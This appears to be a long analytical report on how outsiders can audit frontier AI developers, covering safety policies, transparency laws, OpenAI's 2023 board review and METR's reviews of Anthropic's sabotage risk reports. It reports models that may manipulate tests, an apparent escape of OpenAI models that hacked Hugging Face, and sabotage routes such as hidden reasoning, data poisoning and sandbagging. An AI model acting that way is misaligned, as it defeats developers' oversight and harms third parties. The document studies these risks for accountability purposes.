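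The changelog in version 3.4 lists four further revisions between April 2 and July 8, 2026, so at least six versions applied at some point that year. The evidence an auditor needs has also changed. Checking the old promise to pause, which concerned conduct, would have required training records and the dates on which executives approved the safeguards. Several of the clearest promises in version 3.0 concern publication, such as the risk report every three to six months. Outsiders can check those from publication dates, but a company could keep every one of them while releasing a model that it would have had to hold back under the old policy.

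### Principles for model behaviour

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Outsiders can check whether models follow these documents more directly than they can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, because anyone with an account can question the models.

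Suppose a company's principles forbid its model to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. A tester would write several hundred conversations in which a user asks whether the model is human, varying the language, the length and the user's reasons. In some, a business would have told the model to use a human name. The tester would count the false answers. If there were none in 300 conversations, the true failure rate in similar conversations would probably be below 1% (at 95% confidence, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). That is useful evidence, but in a service with a million such conversations a day, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 false answers daily.

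Outsiders can repeat the test after each update to see whether behaviour has changed. They can also check whether the standing instructions Anthropic publishes for its chatbot contradict its constitution. Principles that require judgement, such as balancing helpfulness against possible harm, are harder to test because graders may disagree about the right answer.

None of this shows whether the company followed its principles when it trained the model. If the model lies about being human, the staff may have carefully trained it not to and failed, or they may never have tried. If it answers honestly, the training may have worked, but the honesty might equally come from a filter added later or from examples that nobody chose with the principles in mind. The model might also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic warns in version 3.0 that its systems may become increasingly able to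 "detect and manipulate testing".

Test results show even less about the decision to release the model. Executives may have seen a report of the same failures and judged them tolerable, or nobody may have looked for them. To find out, an auditor would need the instructions staff used to grade the model's answers in training, a sample of the training data, the internal test results and the dated release approval.

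Anthropic plans to collect some of this evidence. In version 3.0 of its policy, it describes keeping central logs of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for problems, including training that is "out of line with the public Constitution". According to Mowshowitz, the first roadmap set targets of October 1, 2026 for work on upholding the constitution and January 1, 2027 for moving towards such a logging system. Anthropic could revise both targets. The logs could show what a behavioural test cannot, but they would belong to Anthropic, which plans to publish only their status and noteworthy findings. Anthropic would also rely on AI to examine records of how AI was trained, although it recommends in the same policy that developers consider whether advanced systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

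## Reports that developers write about themselves

Outside assessors usually start with documents the developer wrote, such as safety frameworks and transparency reports. Until recently, each company decided whether to publish these and what to put in them. California and the EU now prescribe some of the content, and New York will do so from January 2027. The G7 also invites companies to answer a common set of questions. These documents give auditors dated claims to test, and under some of the rules a company can be fined for making a false claim.

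### A practice from social media

Internet companies began publishing transparency reports in 2010, when Google disclosed more than 1,200 government requests from 36 jurisdictions to remove content or hand over information. Six companies published such reports in 2012, and over 60 did in 2015, after Edward Snowden exposed the scale of American surveillance. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues trace this history in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* and find that the reports had a serious weakness, because each platform chose what to count and how, and outsiders rarely had enough access to check the figures.

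Such reports can reveal much more when rules specify what they must contain. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X had to report how many moderators it had for each language. It had over 2,000 whose main language was English, but no more than two each for Dutch, Polish, Hebrew and several others.

In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues proposed similar reports for foundation models. Developers would publish them regularly, in one place and in a standard format. They would explain how they calculated each figure and answer questions chosen by someone else. The 100 questions came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and 57 of them appeared in none of the six government policies the researchers examined.

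### What the current rules require

| | Hiroshima framework (G7) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Volunteers that develop or deploy advanced AI | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers that sign; the safety chapter covers only the most capable models |
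| Governance and decisions | Open questions about policies, risk management and incidents | How the company reviews risks when deciding on a release, and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework | The same, "in detail" | Who is responsible for each severe risk, and how the company decided to go ahead |
| What the company may withhold | Whatever it likes | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | A great deal from the public, very little from the EU's AI Office |
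| Who reads the reports | The public | The public; a state office receives some confidential summaries | The same | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Penalty for a false statement | None | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission when it requests information |

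California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. The act requires two kinds of public document. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects and follow it. Any developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model. A smaller company's report needs little more than a release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

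According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On this reading, a company could comply by describing its release process in general terms, without naming the person who approves a release.

The redaction rules are more useful to an auditor. A company that removes information must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified. But the law doesn't give outside auditors a right to see the full text or require the company to send it to the state.

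SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers every developer above the computing threshold, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones, so a smaller developer could break the ban without risking a fine under this law. Large developers also face a penalty for failing to follow their own frameworks, and the good-faith exemption does not cover such failures.

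A large developer can still change its framework, but the state's rule requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic's old policy was stricter because it required publication before a change took effect. Under the state's rule, outsiders could spend up to a month judging a company against a framework it had already replaced.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed the amendment that settled its final form, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

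The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes further than California's law in several ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires privately held developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, which could help an auditor look for conflicts of interest. Both states expect confidential summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, normally every three months. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's new office has to agree to it. That office can also add reporting duties by regulation, so the law may become more demanding without another vote.

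The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. Of the four sets of rules, this one comes closest to requiring a decision record. The company still writes the report itself, normally for the AI Office alone, and must publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

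### The first Hiroshima reports

The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which is named after the G7's 2023 summit, opened in February 2025. Developers answer 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes their answers. The framework covers the developer as an organisation more than any single model, so it should suit institutional auditors well.

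*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, covers the first reporting cycle. The researchers read all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of them. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. These differences would make it hard for readers to compare two companies.

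Most answers were general and difficult to verify. Organisations seldom distinguished what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. This was partly because many questions on the form asked whether an organisation did something, not how. The problem was worst in the section on accountability, where the answers revealed little about how companies assign responsibility or make sure that people exercise it.

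Some of the most closely watched developers gave less detail than their resources would have allowed, relying on links to safety frameworks, system cards and policies they had published elsewhere. Links save work and may lead readers to fuller documents, but a company can edit or delete a linked page. An auditor who opens the report a year later may not see the linked text as it was when the company submitted the report, so it would be sensible to require a saved copy of each page.

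Bogen and colleagues would keep the framework but improve its questions. They want companies to state who has authority over high-risk decisions, how staff can escalate a concern, how the board oversees the work, and whether safety teams are independent of product teams. They also want each report to show which parts an outsider has audited, when, and what they found. But more demanding questions might discourage companies from reporting. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report. In an earlier University of Tokyo study, participants objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

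So far, these reports seem to benefit mostly the companies that write them. Writing one can make a company gather its policies in one place, notice gaps and settle who is responsible for what, which would also give a later auditor better records. But a report can bring these benefits even if its published answers are inaccurate.

### Who may approve a release

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks are more specific about who decides. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 with version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the versions in force when SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

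| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Internal experts, and possibly outside ones |
| Who decides | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together |
| What the board learns | Its safety committee can demand reports | The executives share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead |
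| Who can reverse the decision | The board | Not stated |

OpenAI's board has an explicit power to reverse a decision, but it could learn of a release too late to use that power. Anthropic's board hears of a release beforehand, but the company's policy doesn't describe what happens if the board objects. Directors can normally overrule executives anyway, so the two policies may differ less in practice than in wording.

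An auditor can use these details to decide which records to request. At OpenAI, these records would include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, proof that any designated decision-maker had the authority to act, and the reasons for any decision that went against the group's advice. At Anthropic, an auditor would look for two approvals and a message to the board and the trust, all dated before the release.

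In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Failing to follow the voluntary policy would probably not be penalized as a breach of the company's framework, but a misleading statement about following it might still bring a penalty. Auditors should therefore check both documents and report any promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

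### Measuring the gaps in model documentation

Model cards and system cards are the most common reports that developers write about themselves, and California lets developers use them as their transparency reports. For *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and licence information appeared under eight. Anyone who wants to compare companies by computer first has to match the titles that cover the same information.

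The researchers then built an automated scoring system and ran it on 50 models. For each item on a checklist, software searches public sources, and three language models classify the information by majority vote as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Items on safety tests and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, make up 45% of the score. The evaluation cost less than $3 in total.

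Safety information had the largest gaps. Documentation about deceptive behaviour was worth four points per model, and developers missed 148 of the 200 points available across the 50 models (74%). They missed 62% of the points for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and 58% for child safety tests.

The overall scores need more caution. xAI was among the leaders, at about 80%, but scored 14 out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index that same month. The two studies did not assess the same set of models, and the index gives much more weight to training data, computing power and company practices. A developer can therefore look open or secretive depending on the checklist. The paper's own checklist has 23 items in the text but 36 in the table. Its legal baseline comes from Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, while the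 documentation duties for general-purpose models are in Annex XI.

None of the 36 items covers who approved the release, what the reviewers knew or whether anyone objected, so a model card could get full marks without the information an institutional auditor most wants. The method would be more useful for tracking changes. It costs about six cents per model, so an auditor could run it after every update and have a person investigate whenever information disappeared.

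### Alleged breaches of SB 53

No court appears to have found a breach of SB 53 by early December 2026. One of the clearest earlier cases happened before the law applied. xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model that violated it, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, had noticed the violation by comparing xAI's documents. A large developer that violated its own safety policy in this way today could face a penalty.

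The first prominent allegation under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, which the Midas Project said required extra protections against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

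OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the extra protections applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report released with the model, where it had explained what it meant. It said it was confident it complied with SB 53, according to Fortune.

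OpenAI may sincerely interpret the clause this way, but it published the clarification at the same time as the release that depended on it. An auditor could examine earlier drafts, internal guidance and the Safety Advisory Group's papers for evidence of whether staff had always read the clause this way or OpenAI adopted the reading when the safeguards weren't ready. If the clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI was also obliged to publish a revised text and a justification within 30 days.

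A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public first heard of the breach from Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its own role days later, KQED reported. SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

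Under the law's definitions, a company may not have to report losing control of a model that then attacks another business. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

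California has since turned to other laws. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI in September. The state sued on November 16. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies, allegations that closely resemble what SB 53 forbids. Days before the state sued, advocacy groups had prepared a similar case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

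OpenAI disputes the state's account. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and was cooperating with the attorney general.

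The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. If the state's account is accurate, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to obtain more than the company chose to publish.

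*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step in a process where companies disclose their evidence, the government checks it, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. The statute provides little support for that checking. It requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but gives the office no power to inspect a company or demand the records behind a claim. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen independent assessment and make sure state officials are told enough about serious incidents. Since doing the work, one of them has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

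## The investigation of OpenAI's 2023 board decision

The public record of OpenAI's 2023 board decision is unusually full. On November 17, 2023, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. A law firm commissioned by OpenAI investigated in private for three months, and the company published a summary of the findings. A lawsuit later made some of the documents and testimony public, so outsiders can compare that summary with what the people involved said under oath.

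When the board removed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with directors, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his board seat the same day and quit. According to Fortune (2024), hundreds of employees signed a letter asking for both men back, and the head of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, openly supported Altman. On November 21 the board decided to rehire them. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman then left the board: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed.

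### WilmerHale's review

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a committee to oversee a review of the events surrounding the removals. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and advisers to the old board. They examined management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that they identified themselves.

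In the committee's summary, published on March 8, 2024, OpenAI reported WilmerHale's central finding, that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down. The lawyers also found that the directors had not acted out of worry that OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, that it was developing them too fast, that its finances were in trouble, or that it had misinformed investors, customers or partners. They criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024), a technology news site.

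WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately recounted its reasons. The directors therefore did believe Altman had not been candid, but this doesn't settle whether they were right. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not "mandate" removal, though it might still have justified it. The list of subjects that did not prompt the decision includes statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about.

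OpenAI did not publish the list of issues WilmerHale examined or the evidence on each, or say whether the lawyers considered any particular allegation true. It is unclear whether they wrote a full report, because OODA Loop mentions one but the committee's summary mentions only briefings. Companies seldom publish such findings because publicity is generally not in their interest, as Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, explained in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*.

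The review had plenty of evidence, but an audit also needs criteria set in advance and a documented finding on each, and OpenAI published neither. It could have listed the allegations and stated whether the evidence supported each one, without naming witnesses or releasing their messages.

The committee's independence is harder to assess. Taylor and Summers had no part in removing Altman, so they were not reviewing their own decision. But they joined the board as part of the settlement that brought him back, and hired WilmerHale 17 days after the decision to rehire him. A damaging finding would have put them under pressure to reverse that decision. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever later testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

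After the review, the board unanimously endorsed Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again. D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, was still on the board. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, created new board committees and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. It did not say which findings, if any, had prompted each change.

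### The memo and the depositions

More detail came out gradually. In June 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) covered a compilation of concerns about Altman's leadership and the company's safety failures. Such a compilation can gather scattered accounts, but its compilers cannot compel anyone to hand over documents or testify.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of depositions by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, according to Heath's *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

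Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, that helps explain the board's decision. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* covers part of his testimony of October 1, 2025, in which he explained how he prepared the memo. He had already described his concerns to the three directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

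Many of the memo's claims trace back to Murati, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots. She was also Sutskever's source for a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and she had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue in a claim about a safety review, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings the memo described. "It didn't occur to me," he testified. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether any of them had.

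The 52 pages therefore contain much less independent confirmation than their length suggests. The claims may still be true, and Murati later supported one of them under oath. An auditor would trace each claim to the person who saw or heard the event, then look for a record made at the time. Sutskever came to a similar view, testifying that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

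His own interests conflict. At the deposition, his lawyer told him not to put a value on his OpenAI shares. His vested shares were worth $4 billion when the board fired Altman, according to Heath's account of the unsealed evidence. He still had a stake in 2025 and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, so he had financial reasons not to harm the company. But after leaving OpenAI, he had also founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

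### Testimony from the former directors

At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Toner testified that no single event had led to the dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), she described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. He said he had later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to stop the company from being destroyed.

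McCauley testified by video that she was "cautiously optimistic" when she joined the board in 2018 about a nonprofit structure meant to resist investor pressure, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The structure depended on management keeping the board informed, and by 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She attributed repeated crises to Altman's behaviour and described a culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

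If her account is right, board minutes are limited as audit evidence. They can show that directors received a report and approved a decision, but they usually won't show whether the report was misleading. An auditor also has to compare what management told the board with the records of the staff who did the work.

### The summary beside the later record

| Question | OpenAI's summary of 2024 | Later testimony and documents |
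|---|---|---|
| Why did the board remove Altman? | It had lost trust in him | Former directors agree, and describe the behaviour that they say caused it |
| Was the process thorough? | No | Sutskever called it "rushed" and had left important claims unchecked |
| Had Altman misled anyone? | No published finding | Sutskever and Murati say he had |
| Did safety concerns cause the decision? | No | Toner cited honesty and oversight, but one allegation in the memo concerned a safety review |
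| Did his conduct require removal? | No | Sutskever thought removal was appropriate; Musk's governance expert considered the alleged conduct unacceptable |
| What did directors discuss after removing him? | Nothing on this point | According to Sutskever, a merger with Anthropic |

The two records agree best on the process. The later testimony helps explain why the directors gave Altman no chance to respond, since Sutskever did not believe the discussions would continue if Altman learned of them. The decision was less sudden for Sutskever than for the board as a whole. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) says he collected evidence throughout that year. In the deposition he rejected the word "planning"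 because for much of the period he had not thought removal feasible.

The most important disagreement concerns safety. In his memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board. Murati later testified that Altman had misled her about the lawyers' advice, apparently in the same episode. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

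WilmerHale's finding can be reconciled with this. The directors may have acted because they thought Altman was dishonest, without believing that any product was dangerous, and Toner's explanation supports that reading. But if a chief executive misstates whether a model needs a safety review, directors who rely on what he tells them cannot be confident about safety either. The summary does not mention that one of the allegations involved a safety review.

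It also remains unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo went through a safety review. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released the model without one. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether it had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that. Murati could testify directly to what Altman told her, but the safety board's records and Kwon's account of his advice would be better evidence of whether the model needed a review and got one.

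David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk at the trial that a nonprofit's board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned at least $300,000, The Mendocino Voice reported. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he did not need to in order to judge a board's duties.

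Schizer's opinion doesn't necessarily contradict WilmerHale's. He applied the customary practices of nonprofit boards to facts he had been asked to assume. WilmerHale considered what had happened and whether Altman's conduct required the board to remove him, though OpenAI's summary does not explain how the lawyers decided that. Two assessors who accept the same facts could still disagree if one asks whether the board could tolerate the conduct and the other asks whether it had to dismiss him.

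The proposed merger is new information, but the evidence for it comes largely from one witness. Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. WilmerHale may have known about the proposal, since its lawyers could have read the relevant messages and asked everyone on the call, but the summary does not mention it.

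### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's board relied on WilmerHale's review when it expressed full confidence in Altman. The later testimony doesn't show that the lawyers missed anything, because they may have seen the same memo and heard the same accounts. They had 30,000 documents and the cooperation of many current and former insiders, so their record was probably fuller than the one outsiders have now.

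OpenAI's lawyer used Sutskever's deposition to show how much of the memo relied on Murati's account. The lawyer also asked him about an article Toner published in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic and considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. This suggests that relations among the directors were strained for reasons other than questions about Altman's honesty.

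At trial, OpenAI argued that Musk was suing because he was frustrated at failing to gain more control of the company. It played parts of McCauley's and Murati's depositions to show that leaders had thought massive outside investment was necessary, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk's side had already used McCauley's testimony to question whether the nonprofit still controlled the business. Each side chose the passages that suited its case, so trial reports can give a misleading impression of a witness's full account.

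### What courts and attorneys general can obtain

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to examine OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business, which it completed in October 2025. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. One condition was that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release of a model. The two offices published the conditions but do not appear to have published the internal records their staff obtained. Their inquiries were mainly about who would control the company in future, and revealed little about why the board had dismissed Altman.

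A court can order people to produce documents and answer questions under penalty of perjury, which no auditor can do under a voluntary arrangement such as OpenAI's 2026 agreements with outside assessors. This power matters most for former employees and directors, who have no obligation to cooperate with an auditor. But litigants use it to win a case, while an institutional auditor would care most about how the board reached its decision. Sutskever's lawyer objected repeatedly to questions about that process, arguing that the dismissal was relevant to Musk's suit but the process was not.

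Lawyers can also miss documents because they don't ask for them. Sutskever had written a second memo, critical of Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. When Musk's lawyer complained at the deposition that they had withheld it, Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's team had long known about the memo and never requested it. An auditor with a broad right of access could avoid this problem by asking for everything the directors had received before they voted.

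At trial, the dismissal served mainly as evidence about Altman's credibility. Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner when they cross-examined him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. Her warning was sensible in a dispute over a charity's mission, but it left little room to examine how OpenAI reviewed its models. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had emerged after two weeks of testimony.

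On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). It therefore never had to decide whether Altman had been honest with his board. The jury's role was advisory, and the judge adopted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal, but there appears to have been no ruling on an appeal by early December 2026. Even a successful appeal might depend only on when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans, which would leave the dispute over the safety review unresolved.

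## METR's reviews of company risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reads a company's written safety argument within weeks or months, together with material the company has not published, and reports whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all of them about Anthropic. METR also assessed four companies together in early 2026.

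### How METR grades an argument

METR starts with whatever unpublished material the company agrees to share, often including an unredacted copy of the report, and then asks questions in writing or on calls. It picks out the report's main claims and grades each on three scales. "Adequacy of information" covers whether the company explains its evidence clearly and has shared what it easily could. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. "Agreement" records whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

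METR also sorts its individual objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. METR raised no critical issues in its first three reviews.

METR rates its agreement with a conclusion separately from the strength of the argument, so it can find an argument weak and still accept the conclusion on other grounds. METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion.

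In its first two reviews, METR also assessed what Anthropic had cut from the public version, so readers who can't see the redacted passages can learn whether an outsider thought they mattered. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the cuts fairly balanced Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

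### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for requirements that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. The report covered sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes by itself, against its developer's intentions, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible.

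The report covered nine routes to disaster, such as planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models and sabotaging decisions inside a major government. Anthropic also gave three general reasons to doubt all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

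For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also supplied sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its capability thresholds. METR interviewed key employees and used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm the assumptions METR expected its verdict to depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

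METR's follow-up questions included technical ones about how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring software and what had become of a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had seen in early versions of Opus 4. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, which no test of the model could have revealed.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have dangerous goals. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's case relied partly on reading that text. METR thought the model could in theory have simple misaligned thoughts without writing them down, and Anthropic's tests might then have missed them. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier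 models.

METR also rejected some of the supporting evidence. Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 with malicious instructions as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick has little to do with being capable. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since the company would then give it fewer opportunities. METR replied that a model might still have reasons to pretend, such as misleading researchers about long-term trends while waiting for a better chance.

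METR found the redactions small and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its verdict concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in the public version that it had given METR an unpublished estimate of the growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, and Anthropic had fixed many of the others in the meantime. The process improved the report, but it also meant readers never saw the weaker version. In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of a report's original version and Anthropic's revision.

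### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

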